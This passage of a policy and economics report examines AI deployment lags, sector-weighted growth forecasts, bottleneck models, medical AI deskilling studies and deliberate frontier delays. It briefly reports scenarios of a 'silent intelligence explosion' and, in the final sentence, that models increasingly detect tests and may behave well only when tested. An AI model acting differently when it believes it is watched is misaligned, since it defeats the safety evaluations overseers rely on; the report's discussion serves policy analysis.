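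Some approval work can't start early, because a regulator usually wants evidence about the product it is approving. The overlap will be largest where regulators let a company update an approved system without applying again.

### Weighting by sector

A national forecast has to weight each sector by its size. Private services made up 73.1 per cent of American output in the first quarter of 2026, according to official figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes on its data site, FRED (*Value Added by Industry*, 2026). Education, health care and social assistance accounted for 8.7 percentage points of that.

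It takes judgement to decide how much of the rest is regulated. Private services also include banks, insurers, utilities and transport companies. Suppose that regulated work makes up 30 points of the 73.1 and lightly regulated work the other 43.1, and leave out farms, factories, construction and government. The expected share of the economy that AI has changed by the end of 2035 is then

$$0.30 \times 12.5\% + 0.431 \times 50\% \approx 25.3\%$$

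For every ten points that a forecaster moves from lightly regulated to regulated, this figure falls by 3.75 points. Whole sectors are also too coarse a unit, since a hospital's billing office can change years before its radiology department. Private services include rents on buildings, which AI can do little to change.

The 25.3 per cent is an average that the example never actually produces. All sectors wait for the same capability, so they tend to change together. If every lightly regulated sector has the same lag, and every regulated sector does too, there are three possible outcomes in 2035:

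- AI has changed none of these sectors (50 per cent chance).
- AI has changed the lightly regulated sectors, which make up 43.1 per cent of the economy (37.5 per cent chance).
- AI has changed both groups, or 73.1 per cent of the economy (12.5 per cent chance).

The middle outcome needs the most attention from economists, because half the economy has raced ahead while hospitals and banks work much as before.

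### Bottlenecks

A bottleneck is a slow part of the economy that limits total output because the other parts depend on it. Suppose that 70 per cent of the economy becomes ten times as productive and 30 per cent doesn't change. Simple averaging gives 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 7.3, so output would rise 7.3-fold. But people can't replace a hospital stay with ten times as many advertisements. Economists handle this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how readily buyers switch between goods as their relative prices change. At 0.5, a good that becomes 10 per cent dearer than the alternatives loses only about 5 per cent of its sales relative to them. The formula is

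$$\frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y_{\text{old}}} = \left(\sum_i s_i\, g_i^{\frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma - 1}}$$

Here *s*ᵢ is a sector's share of output today and *g*ᵢ is how many times its output grows. With σ = 0.5 both exponents become −1, and the answer is

$$\frac{1}{0.7/10 + 0.3/1} = \frac{1}{0.37} \approx 2.7$$

Bottlenecks matter much less when productivity gains are small. If the 70 per cent became only a third more productive, output would rise by 23 per cent under simple averaging and by 21 per cent under the formula.

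The economist William Baumol described a related effect in the 1960s, now known as Baumol's cost disease. Sectors whose productivity grows slowly take up a growing share of spending because their prices rise relative to everything else. In the example, the unchanged sectors go from 30 per cent of the economy to 81 per cent (0.3 ÷ 0.37), so today's official weights would badly understate how much regulated sectors matter after a boom elsewhere.

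Computers have already gone through something like this. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, report that the share of American business income going to computers fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent, even as computing power exploded. They also work out the limit of the formula when AI makes a share *s* of the economy infinitely productive:

$$\frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y_{\text{old}}} = \left(\frac{1}{1 - s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1 - \sigma}}$$

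With *s* = 0.7 and σ = 0.5, infinite productivity would raise output 3.3-fold, only a little more than the 2.7-fold gain from a tenfold increase in productivity. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, and the studies they cite mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7. Over that range, the 2.7-fold gain could be as low as 1.7-fold or as high as 3.9-fold. Those studies measure how easily firms swap workers for machines, which Jones and Tonetti treat as an upper limit on how easily one task can be swapped for another. The figure for whole sectors could be different.

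The calculation also assumes that workers stay in their current sectors. If they could move freely to the sectors that need them, output would rise 3.7-fold instead of 2.7-fold, and the share of workers in the slow sectors would grow from 30 to about 58 per cent. Licensing rules slow these moves, because a copywriter who loses work to AI can't become a nurse within a month. The same rules that delay AI in a sector can also keep out the workers who would relieve the bottleneck.

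Much of this research extends a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, published in 2019. In their model, automation moves tasks from people to machines, and the tasks that are hard to improve hold back growth. But growth can become explosive if AI takes over every task in both production and research. Jones and Tonetti simulate this. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, incomes in 2060 are only 13 per cent higher than if growth had stayed at its present rate. If the whole economy improves as fast as the computer industry has, growth passes 6 per cent a year by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Simulated income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

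The law can create such tasks. A statute that reserves a whole job for a licensed person limits output as the model describes. A rule requiring human sign-off limits output much less, because signing a document takes far less time than writing it.

The simulation's inputs are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate how much past work machines had taken over. When they halved those estimates, their lower bound on the rate at which machines have been outpacing people in American business fell from 3.6 to 0.1 percentage points a year.

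Other researchers think bottlenecks will matter less. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post on the same research, expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in the fastest scenario it discusses, because it expects automation to come sooner. A model by Davidson and colleagues, summarised in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), allows explosive growth despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough. Both arguments depend on fast automation, which regulated sectors lack in this example. For a 2035 forecast, at least, the bottleneck formula seems safer than simple averaging.

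### AI research needs no permission

Some effects of AI don't pass through a regulated sector, and a forecaster should give them a separate row with its own lag. These include effects on advertising and, most importantly, on AI research. An AI company can use a new model in its own research the day the model is ready, and better research brings the next model sooner.

OpenAI's figures suggest that this is already happening. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimates that the company published in November:

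| Research tasks | Done by AI agents without human help |
|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person 2 to 4 hours | 46% in October, 23% in March |
| Tasks that take a person 4 to 8 hours | 35% in October, 13% in March |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% (August to October) |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% (August to October) |

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the growth doesn't measure capability alone. The 46 per cent figure also doesn't mean that AI does 46 per cent of the research, because people still choose the projects and judge the results. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), high-level planning was a tiny part of agents' output, although agents were by then running for 3.1 workdays for every day of human work.

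METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small experiment that comes closer to measuring speed. METR, which evaluates AI systems, gave people eight hours to make a training program run faster and randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The experiment covered only one task and compared the newer model with an older one, not with unaided work.

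Research has bottlenecks too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour, computing power and data as inputs that could run short when AI improves AI. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert. If AI did half of all research work instantly and the other half took as long as before, research would go only twice as fast. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gives an early answer of "no".

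In the worked example, faster research brings the capability date forward but leaves the lag unchanged. If research doubles in speed from the end of 2028, and each date means the end of its year, the 2031 capability date moves to the middle of 2030 and the 2036 date to the end of 2032. The chance of an impact by the end of 2035 rises from 50 to 62.5 per cent in lightly regulated work and from 12.5 to 37.5 per cent in regulated work. Faster AI research can therefore bring AI into hospitals sooner even if hospitals take just as long to adopt it.

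AI companies can also delay their own work. After a security incident in July, OpenAI paused some training of its newest models for two weeks. In August it restricted work on a model called Astra, and the computing power used for that class of model fell by 59.2 per cent in a week. Other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed computing power. A forecaster should therefore treat a company's pause on one model as a small delay to its research as a whole, unless the pause also covers the other models.

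### Counting the lag twice

Many published estimates already include a lag. Karger and colleagues left it to each respondent to allow for slow adoption, so a forecaster who takes the economists' 3.5 per cent growth for the rapid scenario and then postpones it by ten years counts the lag twice. Their paper also cites Aghion and Bunel's estimate that AI could add 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and notes that it depends on the pair's assumptions about adoption. The worked example avoids double counting by starting from a capability date.

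A forecaster can easily count reliability twice as well. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates of the longest task that AI can finish 80 per cent of the time. Those extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal measure on real work and 41 times as long as Google's. A forecaster can account for that gap by setting a later capability date, or by keeping an early date and allowing more time for repairs, but doing both would count it twice.

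Forecasters can make another mistake with bottleneck models. In the example, the 30 per cent of the economy that doesn't change consists of sectors where the lag hasn't yet ended. Some of them will have changed by 2045, so keeping the share at 30 per cent for that year would treat a delay as a permanent limit. The share should be calculated from the lag and shrink over time.

### Evidence that should move the estimate

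The even odds between 5 and 15 years are a starting point, and news should change them.

| What to watch | Points to a shorter lag | Points to a longer lag |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Medicare pays for a scan that no physician has read | Insurers keep refusing most AI claims |
| Waivers | Utah's renewals go out unreviewed without serious harm, and other states copy the trial | States let their waivers lapse |
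| Liability | More makers cover clinics for their software's mistakes | More insurers exclude AI from malpractice cover |
| Depth of use | AI takes a growing share of hours in licensed tasks | More firms use AI, but only for emails and marketing |
| Repeat launches | Each new state or city takes less time than the last | Each one asks for all the evidence again |
| Autonomy | Banks let AI agents approve loans or send payments | Agents keep only an advisory role |
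| Faults in use | Tools match staff when they run silently on real cases | Users find faults that the tests missed |

Suppose Medicare starts paying for scans that no doctor has read, and that this is three times as likely if the lag is 5 years as if it is 15. Even odds between the two lags become three to one, so the probability of the 5-year lag rises from 50 to 75 per cent. The probability of an impact on regulated work by 2035 rises from 12.5 to 18.75 per cent.

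That is a modest change because the capability may not arrive in time. A forecaster certain of the 5-year lag would still get only 25 per cent, while one certain that the capability would arrive in 2028 would get 50 per cent. News about the lag matters more for a later deadline. By the end of 2041 the capability has arrived in every row, so certainty about the 5-year lag would raise the chance from 50 to 100 per cent.

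Several pieces of news can also have the same cause. If a new administration changes the payment rule and encourages waivers in the same month, a forecaster who adjusts the odds separately for each change will count the election's effect twice.

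## Does the lag buy time for oversight or hide growing risk?

In the worked example, AI has only a one in eight chance of changing regulated work by the end of 2035. Such a delay could give regulators, hospitals and banks years to learn from small mistakes, or it could let dangers grow in places none of them are monitoring.

### The case that the lag buys time

When a tool spreads slowly, its early mistakes reach few people. Utah's phased trial of prescription renewals relies on this.

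Slow adoption also makes better evidence possible, because people still going without the tool can serve as a comparison group. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a Swedish trial in which researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or by two readers, the standard method. They could do this because AI wasn't yet the norm. Researchers studying ChatGPT's effect on lawsuits had no such comparison group.

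Regulators face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait for proof, the harm may already be widespread. A deployment lag eases this dilemma, because regulators can watch the first users before most people are exposed.

Institutions can also use the time to build resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, give the example of programs that search software for security flaws. These programs have long found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them, but defenders have benefited because they have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do. The change was painful, and for a while teenagers could bring down large shopping sites and search engines. Companies adapted by paying people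 to report flaws, building safer browsers and installing patches faster, and governments didn't have to restrict computers.

Kapoor and Narayanan want the same approach to AI. Someone who uses AI to plan a biological attack still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can already tighten the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They think this is more reliable than keeping powerful models from the public, since downloadable models are only months behind the best. The lag matters to this argument because it allows time to build defences. But they don't want to preserve the lag, and Narayanan advises policymakers to promote diffusion as well as improve resilience.

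### The case that the lag hides risk

While AI improves faster than people adopt it, a capability overhang builds up, the stock of things AI can already do but isn't yet used for. If one obstacle was holding back many uses, removing it can release them all at once. Telehealth visits jumped partly for this reason when Medicare lifted its limits on them in 2020.

Smartphones, navigation apps and automatic translation all went from rare to very common in less than a decade, according to *Which type of transformative AI will come first?* by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Forethought points out that a technology can take off once it becomes cheap or reliable enough. Existing platforms can speed up adoption further, as when email companies built spam filters into accounts people already had.

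Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, makes a related argument about robots. Safety certification, the cost of the machines and the difficulty of fitting them into a site all slow the adoption of robots today. Once companies have overcome those obstacles, a software update could improve every robot of the same type faster than a regulator could respond. Liu accepts that this is only a possibility, because most robots that run on general AI models are still in research or early trials.

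Official records can also miss AI that people are already using. In Liu's example, robots take over moving goods around a warehouse, but the workers keep their jobs picking and packing, so employment statistics don't change. Unapproved use, which some health workers admit to, is even harder to detect because it wouldn't appear in insurance claims or on FDA lists.

#### Skills that fade while results improve

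Doctors may lose the ability to work without AI, and their hospital might not notice while the AI is switched on. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera. Endoscopists judge their work by the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

Sánchez summarises a Polish study of 19 endoscopists at four centres that had introduced an AI detection tool. The researchers compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI, some in the three months before the tool arrived and the rest in the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study was not randomised, so a change in patients or workload might explain some of the fall.

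A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it and after they lost access to it. The researchers counted the examinations in which the endoscopist found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
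|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after AI than before it. Whether this contradicts the Polish result depends on how precise the Norwegian estimate is. The odds of finding a growth are the chance of finding one divided by the chance of not finding one, and the Polish fall is equivalent to an odds ratio of

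$$\frac{0.224/0.776}{0.284/0.716} \approx 0.73$$

The plausible range for the experienced Norwegians was 0.76 to 1.12, which just excludes a loss as big as the Polish one but leaves ample room for a smaller one. The Norwegian count also leaves out growths under 5 millimetres, which are the easiest to miss. Together, the studies make a large, general loss of skill unlikely, but a modest one is still quite possible.

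Even a modest loss would matter for human sign-off rules, which are useful only if the person who signs can still spot a mistake. Sánchez also cites a trial in which doctors trained to use AI critically were still misled by its wrong advice.

#### Research that races ahead

AI companies can use a new model in their own research before any customer has it, and hospital regulators and bank supervisors would not see the effects. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues, of the AI Futures Project, now think AI will probably be able to replace all of a company's human researchers in 2027.

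Forethought calls the extreme version the "silent intelligence explosion". On this path, AI has modest effects on daily life until a breakthrough lets it improve itself rapidly, and the world suddenly has to deal with superintelligent AI. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) calls the path "unusually perilous" because governments would face the hardest problem with roughly today's institutions. They would also lack the help that earlier, weaker AI could have given them, such as better ways to coordinate or to automate safety research.

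If experience with ordinary AI prepares people for dangerous AI, the lag leaves people in hospitals and courts less prepared each year, contrary to the usual argument that it buys time for oversight. Forethought therefore suggests speeding up uses of AI that have little to do with building superintelligence.

Forethought doubts that the silent path is likely, because today's systems already seem close to being able to transform parts of the economy, technologies rarely improve in one big jump, and adoption can be swift once the quality is high enough. The last reason is weak for regulated work, since AI eye exams stayed rare for years after the FDA approved them. But lawyers and office workers took up AI quickly, so life outside the AI companies would probably change visibly. A partly silent path seems more plausible, in which AI transforms advertising and software while the sectors that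 governments watch most closely stay much the same.

### What patients lose while they wait

Both arguments leave out the people who go without a useful tool in the meantime. In the Swedish mammography trial, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and the reading workload fell by 44 per cent. At those rates, a programme that screens a million women a year would find about 1,400 fewer cancers during a one-year delay.

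This is an upper limit on the harm. Some of those cancers would have been caught in time at the next screening, and others might never have made the woman ill. The trial didn't measure deaths. Cancers that appeared between screenings were slightly rarer with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76, but the difference could be due to chance.

Colonoscopy allows a rough comparison between the cost of waiting and the cost of lost skill. In a Danish trial of 795 patients, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, endoscopists found adenomas in 59.1 per cent of patients with AI and 46.6 per cent without, a gain of 12.5 points. Take the Polish loss of 6 points at face value and suppose that a doctor uses AI in a share *f* of examinations. The doctor's patients are better off overall if

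$$12.5f > 6(1 - f) \quad\Rightarrow\quad f > 0.32$$

So the tool helps if doctors use it in more than about a third of their examinations. The two figures come from different countries and patients, and the Norwegian trial found no gain for experienced endoscopists, so the threshold could be much higher.

Waiting is still right for some tools. Imagine a trial that takes a year and shows for certain whether a tool works. If it works, it prevents *B* injuries a year. If it doesn't, it causes *H* injuries a year until somebody notices, which takes *k* years without the trial. With a chance *p* that the tool works, waiting for the trial prevents more injuries than it costs if

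$$(1 - p)\,H\,k > p\,B$$

When a tool would do as much good if it works as harm if it fails, and has an even chance of working, a one-year wait is worthwhile if a fault would otherwise go unnoticed for more than a year. If the tool is 90 per cent likely to work, the fault would have to go unnoticed for more than nine years. Epic's first sepsis model was on sale for about three years before its best-known outside test. On the same assumptions, if a fault took that long to find, a hospital should have waited unless it was at least 75 per cent sure that the model worked. Faster detection of faults can therefore justify a shorter lag.

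### Three conditions

The two sides are mostly describing different risks. Three conditions decide whether a lag reduces a particular one:

1. The risk has to pass through the regulated channel.
2. Somebody has to use the time.
3. The lag must not end all at once.

The state controls how drugs are prescribed, so a slow rollout of AI prescribing limits the damage from wrong prescriptions. Cyberattacks, patients' conversations with chatbots and research inside AI companies happen outside such controls, so the lag doesn't limit their risks. It can even make cyberattacks worse, because slow patching delays defenders but not attackers.

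The extra time helps only if people use it. Liu proposes a strict test, under which a government has responded only when it has changed an enforceable duty, opened a formal review or delivered money or other material help. Public statements and early consultations don't count, but the trading halts that regulators introduced after the Flash Crash would.

Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have done little to build resilience. They blame the number of people who can block a decision in Washington, and mention a letter in which members of Congress asked for better coordination on cyber risks. The letter has not yet led to action. This is the weakest point in their position, which depends on ordinary policymaking that they themselves describe as failing.

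A lag that ends suddenly can expose many more hospitals to a hidden fault than gradual adoption would. Suppose 5,000 hospitals will eventually buy a product with a fault that shows up only after a year of real use. If 500 hospitals adopt it each year at an even pace, an average of 250 are using it during the year before the fault is found. If a rule change leads all 5,000 to switch it on at once, the fault affects twenty times as many. Ten years of waiting beforehand wouldn't change that, because the fault couldn't be found until hospitals used the product.

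Kapoor and Narayanan likewise argue that if governments rely on keeping powerful AI from spreading and don't also build up defences, the damage will be greater "when the dam eventually breaks". A single sign-off rule that holds back dozens of uses creates a similar risk, so a regulator who wants to remove it safely should do so one task at a time.

### How the new laws measure up

The EU's AI Act puts strict duties on high-risk uses of AI, including credit decisions, hiring, education and critical infrastructure. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Cooley notes that the EU published an amendment on 24 July that postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the new date for these uses is 2 December 2027, 16 months later. AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028.

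The postponement has the opposite effect of a deployment lag because it delays the rules while leaving companies free to deploy AI. A bank can adopt a new credit model in 2027 without meeting the Act's high-risk duties, though other lending laws still apply. Credit and hiring are regulated channels, so the Act targets the right place for those risks, but its strictest part will not apply for 16 months.

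It is less clear whether Europe is using the time. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the EU wanted companies to have the technical standards and guidelines before the duties began, and work on the standards is continuing. That is a sensible use of the delay if the work finishes. But VdA reports that the EU also postponed member states' deadline for setting up regulatory sandboxes to 2 August 2027. A country that waits until then will have four months to learn from supervised trials before the duties apply, and Utah's first trial was still in its opening phase after seven months.

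The newest American state AI laws apply to the companies that build the most powerful models. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), California's law has been in force since January 2026 and requires those companies to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois has a similar law that also starts in 2027, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) adds that it will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

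These laws satisfy the first condition better than any rule for hospitals or banks could, because they apply where the silent path would begin. But if Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, the first Illinois audits will come after AI can replace a company's researchers. If progress is as gradual as most of the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expect, the audits will arrive in time. Incident reports are useful in either case, but a government learns of a problem from them only after it has happened.

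### A lag made on purpose

AI companies can also create a lag themselves. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend, and its security against theft. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

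Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation to slow the frontier, including a rule that would make every company wait 60 to 90 days, a period that a government agency could extend.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimate how much delay these steps would cause. Both use the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

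| Deliberate delay | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks before pretraining, once | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
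| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The six-week delay has little effect in the model because other research continues. Anthropic's staff and its existing AI keep finding better training methods, which the delayed run can use when it starts. Lifland thinks the estimate of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low. The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies to each new AI model. That effect is still limited because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only a little worse.

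In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) assumes that six more generations of models separate us from AI that Anthropic can't control, and that no progress happens during the 14-day wait for each generation. The waits then add up to 84 days, and he considers even this hopelessly inadequate. Gould and Bostock, who allow for research during the waits, get less than half as much.

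These estimates measure only how far a date moves, not what Anthropic does with the time. Better security against theft would still protect the next model even if it arrived only three days later. Six weeks is also a real sacrifice for a company whose American rivals are, by Amodei's account, rarely more than a few months behind or ahead, but outsiders can't easily tell how large the sacrifice was. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers on to the next stage of work.

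Anthropic's delays affect the channel that matters for the silent path, which hospital rules don't reach, but they cover only one company. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of AI companies wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and would therefore require an international agreement. Amodei thinks that a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

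A deliberate lag can also end abruptly. annawang (2026, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*) warns that if a company delays training, better methods accumulate and the next model can make a bigger leap. Her proposal would let training continue but bar the company from using a new model version for anything except safety testing until a fixed number of days after registering it with an auditor. The wait would start at 10 days and could rise to 90.

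That design directly addresses two of the three conditions. The company can use the new model only to test it, and the auditor has a record of when the 90 days began. But the design can't guarantee that the tests will find anything. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use, so a company could spend all 90 days testing a model that behaves well only because it detects the test.
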